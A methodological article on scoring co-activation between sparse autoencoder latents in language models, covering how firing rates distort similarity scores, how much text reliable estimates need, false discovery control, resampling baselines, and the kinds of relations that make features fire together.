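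The reversal shows that the choice of score can determine a conclusion. It is weaker evidence that $\alpha$ is the right score, because agreement with a theory doesn't prove that a measurement is correct.

A second example from Mainali and colleagues is closer to SAEs because nearly everything in it is rare. Bacteria exposed to 12 antibiotics developed few of the possible mutations. The sets of mutations for different antibiotics had low Jaccard overlaps, which suggested that resistance to one antibiotic seldom brings resistance to another. But many of these pairs had a positive $\alpha$, which means they shared more mutations than expected by chance. A low Jaccard overlap between rare latents can hide a relationship in the same way.

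### What the corrections fix and distort

Several scores correct for firing rates, but they measure different things. The table compares them on six feature pairs in a corpus of a million tokens. The pairs include sport and tennis, as well as the earlier pair that shares only ten of 1,000 tokens. "Scaled phi" is phi divided by the maximum value that the two firing rates allow.

| Firings and joint count | Jaccard | Lift | Normalised PMI | Phi | Scaled phi | Log odds ratio |
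|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 each, 500 shared | 0.33 | 500 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 each, 10 shared | 0.005 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 each, 50,000 shared | 0.33 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 each, all shared | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 10,000 (sport) and 100 (tennis), 100 shared | 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | infinite |
| 1 each, 1 shared | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |

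Lift has a chance level of 1 at all firing rates, and its logarithm, pointwise mutual information (PMI), has a chance level of 0. But the highest possible lift is $1/q$, where $q$ is the rate of the more frequent feature, so very rare pairs can have very high lift. In a sample of a million tokens, two latents that each fire once, on the same token, have a lift of a million. Two latents that always fire together on 10% of tokens have a lift of 10, the same as the pair that shares 1% of its firings. A list of the pairs with the highest lift will therefore consist mostly of very rare latents, many of which may have fired together only once or twice.

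Frequency also affects scores in medical research on which diseases occur in the same patients. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016) finds that relative risk, which is the same ratio as lift, favours pairs of diseases with a low expected joint count, while phi favours pairs with a high one. *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient data* addresses this by requiring an expected joint count of at least 1. On a million tokens, the same threshold would exclude any pair of latents that each fire fewer than 1,000 times. Two latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 would need ten billion tokens to be included.

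Normalised PMI divides PMI by the negative logarithm of $r$, the share of contexts in which both features fire. Identical firing sets then score 1 whatever their rate, and independent features still score 0. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this score to find latents that occur in the same documents but have dissimilar labels. The study also tried the larger of the two conditional rates, which doesn't correct for frequency, but more pairs scored highly and it was harder to choose a cut-off. Normalised PMI still gives the highest possible score to two features that each fire only once, in the same context. Among pairs that share the same fraction of their firings, it also scores the rarer pair higher (0.82 against 0.54 in the table).

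Dividing phi by its ceiling removes the penalty for unequal rates, so the sport and tennis latents score 1. Pohle and colleagues call this Cole's coefficient when the association is positive; for a negative association, it divides by the size of the floor instead. If $o$ is the share of the rarer feature's contexts in which the other feature also fires, then

$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi_{\max}} = \frac{o-q}{1-q}$$

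Dividing phi by its maximum gives the overlap coefficient with the chance level subtracted. This score works well for finding cases where one firing set contains another, but it doesn't show whether two features are interchangeable. Like the overlap coefficient, it also gives a perfect score to any pair in which one latent fires on a single token and the other is active on that token. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, note that the division calls for caution when the rates are far apart, which is when the correction matters most.

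Another approach is to standardise the joint count by subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation under the hypergeometric distribution. This turns out to be phi in different units:

$$z = \frac{n_{ij}-n_in_j/N}{\text{standard deviation}} = \sqrt{N-1}\;\varphi$$

On a given corpus, standardising the joint count ranks pairs exactly as phi does, so it leaves in place the ceiling set by the features' firing frequencies. The standardised count also grows with the amount of text, even if the relationship between the features stays the same, because it measures how surprising an overlap is rather than how large it is.

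Standardising Jaccard isn't exactly equivalent, because Jaccard doesn't increase linearly with the joint count. In simulations by Mainali and colleagues, unrelated species had standardised scores that correctly centred on 0 but were skewed. Scores of 2 and −2 indicated associations of different strengths, and the meaning of a given negative score changed with the prevalence of the species.

Unlike phi, the odds ratio has no upper limit at any fixed firing rates, as Olivier and Bell point out. However, it can make a slight overlap between rare features look important. The pair that shares 10 of 1,000 firings has a log odds ratio of 2.3, not far below the 2.8 of the dense pair that shares half. Yule's $Q$, which converts the odds ratio to a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.82 for the rare pair. Most people would take that to mean the features are closely related, although each fires without the other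 99% of the times it fires. Pohle and colleagues also observe, more generally, that when two rates are small and equal, $Q$ can be close to 1 while Cole's coefficient is only 0.7.

The log odds ratio also becomes infinite if one feature never fires without the other, or if the two never fire together. *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a software package for calculating $\alpha$ (Mainali and Slud, 2025), therefore caps its estimates, usually at about ±10. Mainali and Slud advise against interpreting the difference between capped and ordinary values, and recommend reporting the finite end of a confidence interval instead. The cap could hide differences between pairs of sparse latents. For example, two latents that each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and share 950 of them have a log odds ratio of 12.8, so the package would give them about the same value as a pair that fires on exactly the same tokens.

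No two of these scores are interchangeable at all firing rates. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, simulated pairs of random yes-or-no variables at 15 combinations of rates and grouped the scores that behaved alike. The grouping when both rates were 0.1 had an agreement of 0.94 with the grouping when the rates were 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement by chance. Its agreement with the grouping when both rates were 0.5 was only 0.05.

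The choice of score should therefore depend on the purpose of the comparison. Jaccard or phi is suitable for finding duplicates or counterparts, once the researcher has checked that the overlap exceeds chance. Scaled phi or the conditional rates are better for finding a narrow feature inside a broad one. Lift and the log odds ratio show how far a pair departs from independence, but they need a minimum expected joint count so that single coincidences don't dominate the results. Publishing $n_i$, $n_j$, $n_{ij}$ and $N$ would let readers calculate any of these scores.

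### Matching latents between Mamba and Pythia

A Jaccard overlap can be impossible to interpret without firing rates. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE for Mamba-130m with one for Pythia-70m. Pythia is a transformer, which can access every earlier token in its input, while Mamba compresses them into a fixed-size summary. They wanted to know whether this difference leads the models to learn different concepts.

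They ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through both models and counted any activation above zero as firing. For each of the 12,288 Mamba latents, they searched the 32,768 Pythia latents for the one with the highest Jaccard overlap. These maximum overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.411, and all but three were above 0.35. They classified these 12,285 latents as aligned and concluded that the two models represent nearly all concepts in virtually the same way.

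Nagaraj and colleagues chose the 0.35 cut-off from the observed scores. They acknowledge that no baseline existed for such a comparison and suggest that future work sample random pairs of latents. The paper gives no firing rates, and the significance of a 0.35 score depends heavily on them. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, their overlap by chance is 0.005, and 0.35 would be strong evidence of a match. If each fires on 52% of tokens, their overlap by chance is about 0.35. Even a single Pythia latent that fired on nearly every token would score about 0.35 or more against any Mamba latent with a firing rate above about 0.35.

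High firing rates may explain why no match between latents from Mamba and a different kind of language model scored below 0.23. Mendoza-Smith compared two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same model from different random seeds, and found that 68% of latents had no match above 0.1. It would be surprising for latents from two different kinds of model to match so much better, although the two studies used different SAE designs and amounts of text. If high firing rates are the explanation, more than 4,000 Mamba latents must be active on a typical token, so reporting the average number of active latents would help settle the question.

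Each published score is the highest of 32,768, so random pairs alone would not be a fair baseline. A better test would shift one model's firing records by a large number of tokens and repeat the whole search. This would preserve firing rates and bursts but break any connection between the two models' responses to the same text.

The matched latents are not close to identical, even if their overlap turns out to be far above chance. At the highest overlap in the study, 0.411, two latents with equal firing rates would share only 58% of their firings.

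The missing baseline also affects the study's main example of how the models differ. The best Pythia match for one Mamba latent scores 0.324. The Mamba latent's listed examples include a slash in a web address, the hyphen in "K-12" and part of a Spanish word, while the Pythia latent's are all line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba packs several patterns into one latent because its memory is limited, though they acknowledge that the smaller Mamba dictionary could have the same effect. The two latents may also not be counterparts, and may overlap mainly because both fire often.

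### Rare latents that look novel

High firing rates can create false matches, and low firing rates can make latents seem to have no match. For example, in the sparsest version of Mendoza-Smith's restricted SAE, the "novel" latents (those with a best Jaccard overlap below 0.1) had a median firing rate of 0.82%. A latent with that firing rate can't reach an overlap of 0.1 with any latent that fires on more than 8.2% of tokens, even if the second latent fires every time the first one does.

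To measure the effect of rarity, Mendoza-Smith replaced each latent's firing set with random sets of the same size, drawing 20 for each latent. The table gives the share of latents that count as novel:

| Non-zero entries per direction | Restricted SAE | Random firing sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Random sets almost always count as novel, so rarity alone would be expected to produce a high share of novel latents. Mendoza-Smith therefore concludes in an appendix that rarity inflates part of the count. The main text describes the sparsest version's novelty of 81% as well above the result for random sets, but this contradicts the appendix, where the random sets score higher.

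The better evidence that the restricted SAE finds different latents comes from comparing it with two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds. The share is 0.68 for the two ordinary SAEs and 0.17 higher for the sparsest restricted version. It is also 0.68 with 50 non-zero entries per direction, and 0.60 with 200, so only the sparsest version clearly differs from an ordinary SAE by more than a change of seed would. Even this comparison would be more convincing if the latents in both cases had similar firing rates.

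The threshold also allows a rare latent to count as novel when it overlaps with another latent far more than chance would predict. Suppose a restricted latent and an ordinary one each fire on 0.82% of tokens and have a Jaccard overlap of 0.09. They share about 17% of their firings, 20 times as many as if they were independent, but the restricted latent still counts as novel if it has no better match.

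## How much text does a reliable score need when features fire rarely?

For most pairs of SAE latents, the number of tokens on which both fire is too small to compare reliably with the number expected by chance. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 10,000. In 10 million tokens, each fires about 1,000 times, but if they are independent, we expect them to fire together only 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.1 times.

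### What zero joint firings can show

When firing is rare, the joint count of two independent latents closely follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing no joint firings is $e^{-Npq}$. For an expected count of 0.1 this is 0.90, so a count of zero is no evidence that the two latents avoid each other. Zero becomes surprising at the usual 5% level only when $e^{-Npq}$ falls below 0.05, which requires

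$$N > \frac{\ln 20}{pq} \approx \frac{3}{pq}$$

For this pair that is about 300 million tokens. Because the requirement depends on the product of the two rates, it grows very quickly as latents get rarer:

| Firing rate of both latents | Expected joint count in 10 million tokens | Tokens needed for 100 firings of each | Tokens needed before zero joint firings is surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 3 million |
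| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 10 million | 30 billion |

Searching for duplicates takes far less text. If two latents fire 1,000 times each and never together, the expected number of joint firings in that much text is probably below 3, so they share at most about 0.3% of their firings and can't be near-copies. If two latents share half their firings, even 100 firings of each are enough to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points.

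Wider dictionaries need more text. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fired together on about 2 million tokens, using SAEs for GPT-2 small with 768 to 49,152 latents. As the dictionary grows, the number of latents active on a token levels off at around 30. Beyond that point, doubling the dictionary halves the average firing rate, so two average latents are expected to fire together a quarter as often. In their sample, the expected count for such a pair is about 3 with 24,576 latents and 0.8 with 49,152.

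Clarke and colleagues found that observed joint counts were more spread out than expected ones, with many pairs firing together less often than chance would predict and some more often. Some of this spread would appear even if all latents were independent. A pair with an expected count of 0.8 must have a whole-number observed count, and a count of 0 doesn't mean the latents are negatively associated. The result is more convincing for the small dictionaries, where expected counts are much larger and random scatter matters less.

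### Coincidences among 302 million pairs

The opposite error is to take a few coincidences for a relationship. A dictionary of 24,576 latents contains about 302 million pairs. If every latent fired independently on one token in 10,000, the Poisson distribution gives the number of pairs that would still fire together in 10 million tokens:

| Joint firings | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 29 million |
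| At least 2 | 1.4 million |
| At least 3 | 47,000 |
| At least 4 | 1,200 |
| At least 5 | 23 |
| At least 6 | 0.4 |

A pair with two joint firings has a lift of 20, so a list of pairs with a lift of at least 20 would have 1.4 million entries even in a dictionary of unrelated features. About 90% of those pairs would have no joint firings in another 10 million tokens. This is a good reason to choose interesting pairs on one half of the documents and score them on the other half.

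The simplest way to exclude coincidences is to require a minimum joint count. A minimum of six would remove nearly all the coincidences in the table, but no single minimum suits every firing rate. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 have an expected joint count of 10, and 93% of such pairs would still pass. Linguists have a similar problem when they search a corpus for recurring word sequences. Bestgen found in *Evaluating the frequency threshold for selecting lexical bundles* that the usual minimum frequencies were high enough to exclude chance sequences of four words, but questionable for sequences of two.

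### Controlling false discoveries

A significance test adjusts for firing rates by giving each pair a p-value, the probability that independent latents with the same rates would fire together at least as often. A threshold of 0.05 would still let through up to 15 million of the 302 million independent pairs. Dividing that threshold by the number of pairs makes even one false positive unlikely, but the resulting threshold, about 2 in 10 billion, would discard many real relationships.

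The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs it accepts. With $m$ pairs and a tolerated share of $\alpha$, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$.
3. Accept the first $k$ pairs.

In the dictionary above, chance would produce about 23 pairs with five or more joint firings. If up to 5% of accepted pairs may be due to chance, the procedure accepts pairs with five joint firings only if at least about 460 pairs have five or more. The standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but it is only approximate here because every latent takes part in thousands of pairs.

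The same correction is useful when a label takes the place of one feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that correlating activations with task labels runs into multiple testing, and that common ways of validating latents don't control the false discovery rate. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) controls it with Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.001 when testing which of 16,384 latents from a protein model fire in more sequences of one set than of a comparison set. It then keeps only latents that have a log odds ratio above 1 and fire in at least 5% of the sequences in the first set. The log odds threshold excludes latents whose difference is statistically significant but small.

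A fixed threshold can also be adequate if real relationships are common. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used PMI to link latents of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Each layer has 4,608 latents and about 10.6 million pairs, and the number of links falls from 446,000 in the first layer to 328,000 in the seventeenth. If a researcher instead tested every pair at a p-value threshold of 0.001 and a similar number passed, chance would account for only about 10,600 of them, or about 3%, as long as the p-values were right.

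### From 10 to 100 million tokens

Before comparing latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues checked how much text they needed. They counted the pairs that fired together ten times or fewer, because correlations based on so few joint firings might be spurious. For layers 4 and 5, such pairs made up at least 96% of the 604 million pairs at 2 million tokens and 86% at 10 million tokens, which is still more than 500 million pairs.

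They also computed Pearson correlations on 100 million tokens and compared them with those from 10 million. The average absolute difference was 0.00019, so they concluded that 10 million tokens were enough.

This average is a poor guide to rare pairs, because most correlations are close to zero in both samples and hardly change. Fewer than half of the 24,576 latents in a typical layer have a match in the next layer with a correlation of 0.95 or above. If there were 12,000 such matches and each correlation changed by 0.5 when the team used more text, the average over all 604 million pairs would rise by only 0.00001. An average of 0.00019 could include about 230,000 changes of that size.

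The strong matches may still be right. Two latents that fire 1,000 times each and correlate at 0.95 will usually share hundreds of firings, which is ample data. The doubtful matches are between latents that fired only a few times. A more useful check would report the change separately for pairs with few joint firings, pairs with many, and pairs near the cut-off.

The sets of undefined correlations in the two samples also overlapped by 97.7%. A Pearson correlation is undefined only if one of the latents never varies. Balcells and colleagues interpret an undefined entry as a pair that never fired together, but such a pair has a correlation just below zero if both latents fire at some point. The overlap may therefore show mainly that the same latents never fired in either sample.

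### Tokens from one document are not independent

All of these calculations treat tokens as independent draws, but people collect text in whole documents. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) makes this point about tests for words that are unusually common in a corpus, noting that a word may occur several times in some texts and not at all in others. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that a model that doesn't account for this clustering flags many words as unexpectedly frequent.

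Latents that respond to a topic or a name cluster in the same way. Suppose that whenever two of the rare latents coincide, they do so ten times in the same document. The expected joint count in 10 million tokens is still 0.1, but it now comes from a 1% chance of a run of ten. This makes both errors worse:

- **Zero joint firings:** A count of zero becomes surprising only after about 3 billion tokens instead of 300 million.
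- **Coincidences:** About 3 million of the 302 million independent pairs would have ten or more joint firings, where the earlier calculation predicted almost none.

Requiring at least ten joint firings does not protect against runs of firings within a single document. Requiring joint firings in several documents works better. The protein study avoids much of the problem by counting each sequence once, however often a latent fires in it. Kendiukhov's 4 million token positions come from only 2,000 cells, all of one cell line, so a test that treated the positions as independent would overstate the evidence.

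### Resampling whole documents

To measure the uncertainty of a score, a researcher can resample documents instead of tokens. This is called a document bootstrap:

1. For each document, record the number of tokens, the firings of each feature and the joint firings. For Pearson correlation, record the sums of activations, squares and products.
2. Draw as many documents as the corpus contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
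3. Add up the records of the drawn documents and recompute the score.
4. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is an approximate 95% interval.

Resampling whole documents keeps bursts of firing together. If all of a pair's joint firings are in one document, about 37% of the resamples leave that document out, so the confidence interval extends down to zero. Resampling individual tokens would hide this weakness by counting each joint firing as separate evidence.

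Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole SAEs using a bootstrap that resamples documents. Each resample uses the same documents for every pair of SAEs, which preserves the dependence between the comparisons. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals become accurate as the number of documents grows.

Another test of the method used artificial documents with known true values and two small dictionaries, one with three latents and the other with four. Each trial produced intervals for four quantities at once. Three of these describe how the latents of one dictionary correspond to those of the other, and the fourth measures the overall discrepancy. Coverage is the share of 200 trials in which all four intervals contained the true values, and it should be 95%. In one version, a type of document with a probability of 0.5% had a large effect on the results.

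| Documents in the sample | Coverage, ordinary case | Coverage, rare influential documents | Chance that a sample includes the rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94.5% | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| 256 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 1,024 | 95.5% | 92.5% | 99.4% |
| 4,096 | Not tested | 93.5% | Almost 100% |

At 64 documents, 145 of the 200 samples missed the rare type, and the intervals failed in all 145. Resampling can't reveal variation that the original sample doesn't contain. Suvorikova and colleagues prove for a simple case that coverage with $N$ documents can't exceed $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the probability of a given document type. The first two rows follow this formula closely.

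On real text, intervals calculated from the variation between documents had coverage between 91.5% and 97.0% in repeated samples from pools of 768 children's stories. But each of the 64 latents in the SAEs fires in at least 435 of the stories on each topic, so the result doesn't show that the intervals would work for rare latents.

If two features never fire together in the sample, they never do in any resample either, so the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero. The Poisson argument is better here. If none of $D$ documents contains a joint firing, the share of documents with one in the wider population is probably below $3/D$.

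### Shuffling without breaking up bursts

An interval shows how precise a score is, but not what score unrelated features would produce. To estimate that, a researcher can shuffle the data to remove any relationship and recompute the score. Chung and colleagues do this in their test for Jaccard overlap by resampling the two records separately. Their method treats every site as an independent draw, which is not a safe assumption for neighbouring tokens.

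It is hard to remove the relationship between two features without removing anything else. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text to test how much of its structure depends on word order. The shuffle keeps the word counts but destroys the bursts. Scattering a feature's firings over random tokens, as the hypergeometric distribution assumes, likewise keeps the number of firings but destroys their bursts.

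*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, shuffles the entries of the finished co-activation table. This keeps the overall distribution of co-activation strengths but changes which pairs they belong to. The study uses the shuffle to test whether the table as a whole has a meaningful pattern, and it works for that purpose. It can't show whether a particular pair fires together more often than chance would predict, because a shuffled entry may come from features with very different firing rates.

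Shifting one feature's record relative to the other's avoids both problems. This method places all documents end to end, moves one feature's whole record forward by a large random number of tokens, and wraps the end around to the beginning. The feature's bursts stay almost intact, but its firings now line up with unrelated text. Over all possible shifts, the average joint count is still $n_in_j/N$, but bursts greatly widen the spread around it. Shifting would also provide a baseline for the Mamba and Pythia comparison.

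For example, suppose two latents each fire 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, in ten separate runs of 100 tokens. When one latent's firings are shifted along the text relative to the other's, at least 99.8% of shifts produce no joint firings, and the rest produce about 50 on average. Fifty joint firings would be practically impossible if the firings were scattered singly, but with these runs, about one shift in 1,000 produces 50 or more. A dictionary with 302 million such pairs would therefore contain hundreds of thousands with at least 50 joint firings by chance.

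Shifting a feature's activations can move them away from the position where it normally fires, such as the start of a document. Cutting all documents to the same length and shifting by whole documents avoids this. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also matches for length when it measures how persistently a latent fires. It compares how often the latent fires in two neighbouring chunks of one document with how often it fires in two chunks of similar length from different documents. The difference would show which latents are bursty enough to make a token-by-token shuffle misleading.

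The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 shifts, the minimum is about 0.001, far too coarse for testing 302 million pairs. Chung and colleagues recommend at least five to ten times as many resamples as there are contexts, which means at least 50 million for 10 million tokens. They also suggest pooling the shuffled scores when there are many comparisons. For latents, it would make sense to pool only pairs with similar firing rates and burstiness.

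The range of the shift also determines the level of co-firing expected by chance. For example, two latents might fire only in recipes, which make up 1% of a 10-million-token corpus. If each fires on a random 10% of recipe tokens, each fires 10,000 times and they coincide about 1,000 times. Shifts across the whole corpus give an average of 10 joint firings, so the pair appears to fire together 100 times as often as chance. Shifts within each recipe give about 1,000, which matches the observed count, because the two latents fire in the same type of document but independently within it.

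## What kinds of relation make two features fire together?

The two recipe latents fire together far more often than chance, but two copies of the same latent do too, so a high score alone doesn't show how two features are related. The table lists six common relations, each with a pattern that can help identify it.

| Relation | Example | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One concept found twice | Two latents for mentions of parents | Each rarely fires alone, and their strengths rise and fall together |
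| General concept and special case | Sport and tennis | The narrow feature almost never fires without the broad one |
| Parts of one phrase | "each" and "other" | They fire a fixed number of tokens apart |
| Two attributes of one token | The decade and last digit of a year | Each often fires alone, and they may be independent among tokens of that kind |
| Competing readings of a word | "how" in a question or as a matter of degree | One feature's strength falls as the other's rises |
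| Shared topic or format | Two latents for different parts of computer code | The excess over chance disappears within the topic |

### Clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b

Clarke and colleagues searched for groups of connected latents in GPT-2 small and in Google's larger, more recent Gemma-2-2b. They counted how often each pair of latents fires on the same token and built a graph in which each latent is a point and each pair's Jaccard overlap is the weight of the line between them. Because weak lines connected very many latents, they removed all lines below a minimum weight, chosen so that the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up isolated, and the rest formed clusters.

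To see what a cluster responds to, they collected tokens that activate its latents and measured how strongly each token activates each latent. They used principal component analysis to reduce these strengths to a few coordinates, then plotted the tokens. Tokens that activate the latents in similar ways lie close together.

In Gemma-2-2b, many latents fire on the marker that opens every text, which produced strong but spurious links between them. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, and two unrelated latents each fire on all 1,000 opening markers and on 200 other tokens, but never together on the text itself. They share 1,000 of the 1,400 tokens on which either fires, a Jaccard overlap of 0.71. Clarke and colleagues solved this by ignoring the start, end and padding markers. GPT-2 small didn't have the problem, because its SAEs were trained without the opening marker.

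As the dictionaries for GPT-2 small grew from 768 to 49,152 latents, pairs that fired together more often than chance became rarer, and the clusters became smaller. Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, suggests that this is probably because of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. For example, a small dictionary might need both a "red" latent and a "circle" latent to represent a red circle, while a larger one could have a single latent for red circles.

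The method may also contribute to the shrinking clusters. A cluster limited to 200 latents can contain 26% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest, so larger dictionaries may need a higher minimum weight.

### One concept found twice

Two features for the same concept should fire on nearly the same tokens, so few tokens should fall in the two cells of the table where only one fires. Their activation strengths should also match.

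Neurons can duplicate each other's function in this way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by how often they influence the same prediction. The paper scores each neuron at the last token of each prompt by multiplying its activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the log probability of the model's most likely next token. It then selects the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counts how often two neurons are selected for the same prompt, across about 10 million prompts, correcting for how often each one is selected. A neuron with zero activation scores zero, so this method counts only prompts where both neurons are active and affect the prediction.

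One of the resulting groups has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing several disrupts the prediction, as we would expect if the neurons largely duplicate each other.

Latents that look like duplicates can respond differently to related words. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found three latents that all fire strongly on the word "first". On average, one was more active on "first" than on words such as "second" and "third", while the other two were about equally active on all of these words. The lists of top-activating examples had not shown this difference.

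Other pairs are only partial duplicates. Suvorikova and colleagues matched the latents of two SAEs by dividing up their energy, meaning their average squared activation. Their method assigns each latent's share of its dictionary's energy to latents in the other dictionary, favouring those with similar activations, until all the energy on both sides is matched. In one matched pair, both latents had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, the method assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's energy, so the second also matched other latents in the first dictionary.

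If two different concepts always appear together in a corpus, their features can fire in exactly the same pattern as two duplicate features would. A researcher can't distinguish the two cases with any score calculated from that corpus, and would need text in which the concepts occur separately.

### A general concept and its special cases

A narrow feature, such as one for tennis, may fire almost only when a broader one, such as one for sport, also fires. If a broad feature has several special cases, each should fire with it but rarely with the others.

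O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this pattern to find what they call feature families. They trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text) of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. The context is therefore an abstract rather than a token. They built the families as follows:

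1. Keep only latents whose automatically generated labels are good at predicting when they fire.
2. Divide each pair's joint count by the number of times one of the latents fires, and link the pair if the result is above 0.1.
3. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A latent with no link pointing to it is the parent of a family.
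5. Remove the parents and repeat, which reveals smaller families. The team did three rounds.

One family from the astrophysics abstracts concerns machine learning and includes latents for deep learning, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

The table shows two ratios for each SAE. The first is how often a parent fires with its children, divided by how often the children fire with each other. The second is how often features in the same family fire together, divided by how often features in different families do.

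| Abstracts | Latents in the SAE | Parent with child ÷ child with child | Within families ÷ between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.00 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 3.50 | 7.33 |
| Computer science | 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 |

Both ratios are above 1 for every SAE, partly because of how the method builds families. If all the latents in a family fired independently, the first ratio would equal the parent's firing rate divided by a typical child's. The method always makes the more frequent latent the parent, so chance alone would give a ratio above 1. A ratio of 11 is good evidence of a hierarchy only if the parent fires much less than 11 times as often as its children. The second ratio is also likely to be above 1 because the method groups latents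 that fire together.

The second ratio also depends on ignoring how strongly the latents fire. When O'Neill and colleagues multiplied the latents' activations instead of counting joint firings, the ratio fell to 0.89 and 1.07 for the two smaller computer science SAEs. The multiplied version doesn't correct for firing frequency, so a few frequently firing latents may have caused the drop. O'Neill and colleagues also describe the families with low interpretability scores as mostly spurious.

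### Parts of one phrase

Features that respond to successive words of a phrase rarely fire on the same token, but they often fire close together, much like the two Arabic latents. Counting by block detects this relation but doesn't distinguish it from a shared topic.

Shifting one latent's record by a token can help distinguish latents that fire on adjacent words in a phrase from latents that share a topic. Suppose that, in a million tokens, one latent fires on all 1,000 occurrences of "each", another fires on all 2,000 occurrences of "other", and the phrase "each other" appears 400 times. The latents never fire on the same token. If we move the second latent's record back by one token, they coincide 400 times, whereas we would expect 2 if they fired independently. Two latents that only share a topic wouldn't usually have such a sharp peak at one distance.

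A phrase can also make several features fire on the same token. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons that raise the probability of "each" when the phrase "each other" is coming, but not in other contexts. Without them, the model's most likely next word after "farmers often come together to help" changes from "each" to "their". Shifting the records wouldn't help here, and a researcher would have to read the contexts to discover the phrase.

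### Two attributes of one token

Latents can fire together because they represent different properties of the same token. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight latents that fire on days of the week. Seven of them represent one day each. The eighth fires on day names with no space before them, which GPT-2 treats as separate tokens. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday, and its role only becomes clear from how it fires with the other seven.

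This cluster looks like a feature family, with one latent connected to several others that rarely fire with each other. They differ in how often one latent fires without the other. A general weekday latent would fire whenever the Friday latent does, but the no-space latent is silent when "Friday" follows a space. Clarke and colleagues found similar clusters in which the central latent marks British or American spelling, or distinguishes "German" from "Germans".

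*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes another example in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Some latents respond to the last digit of a year, so they fire on every tenth year, while others carry information about the decade. Suppose all the years of a century are equally common in a corpus. A latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1980s each fire on 10% of the years, and they fire together only on 1987, which is 1% of the years, as they would if they were independent. But if years make up 0.5% of all tokens, the two latents fire together 200 times as often as chance predicts across the whole corpus. This excess arises entirely because both latents respond only to years.

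### Mixtures and competing readings

Two latents can also fire together on a token that falls between the cases each represents. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster that fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One latent is active in all of these expressions, and the others show which quantity is meant:

| Text | Other latents active |
|---|---|
| "some of" | "Some of" |
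| "all of" | "All of" |
| "each of" | "One of a given number" and "all of" |
| "many of" | "Some of", and "all of" more weakly |
| "almost all of" | "All of", and "some of" more weakly |

The relative strengths of the "some of" and "all of" latents therefore indicate a position on a scale. A two-by-two table would show only that the latents sometimes fire together.

A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fires mainly on the word "how". One latent responds to "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), another to matters of degree ("how difficult this issue is"), and two others to the way something is done ("how the EU should change"). Clear cases mostly activate the latents for one use, but latents for more than one use are active on ambiguous cases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest this may reflect the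 model's uncertainty about the meaning.

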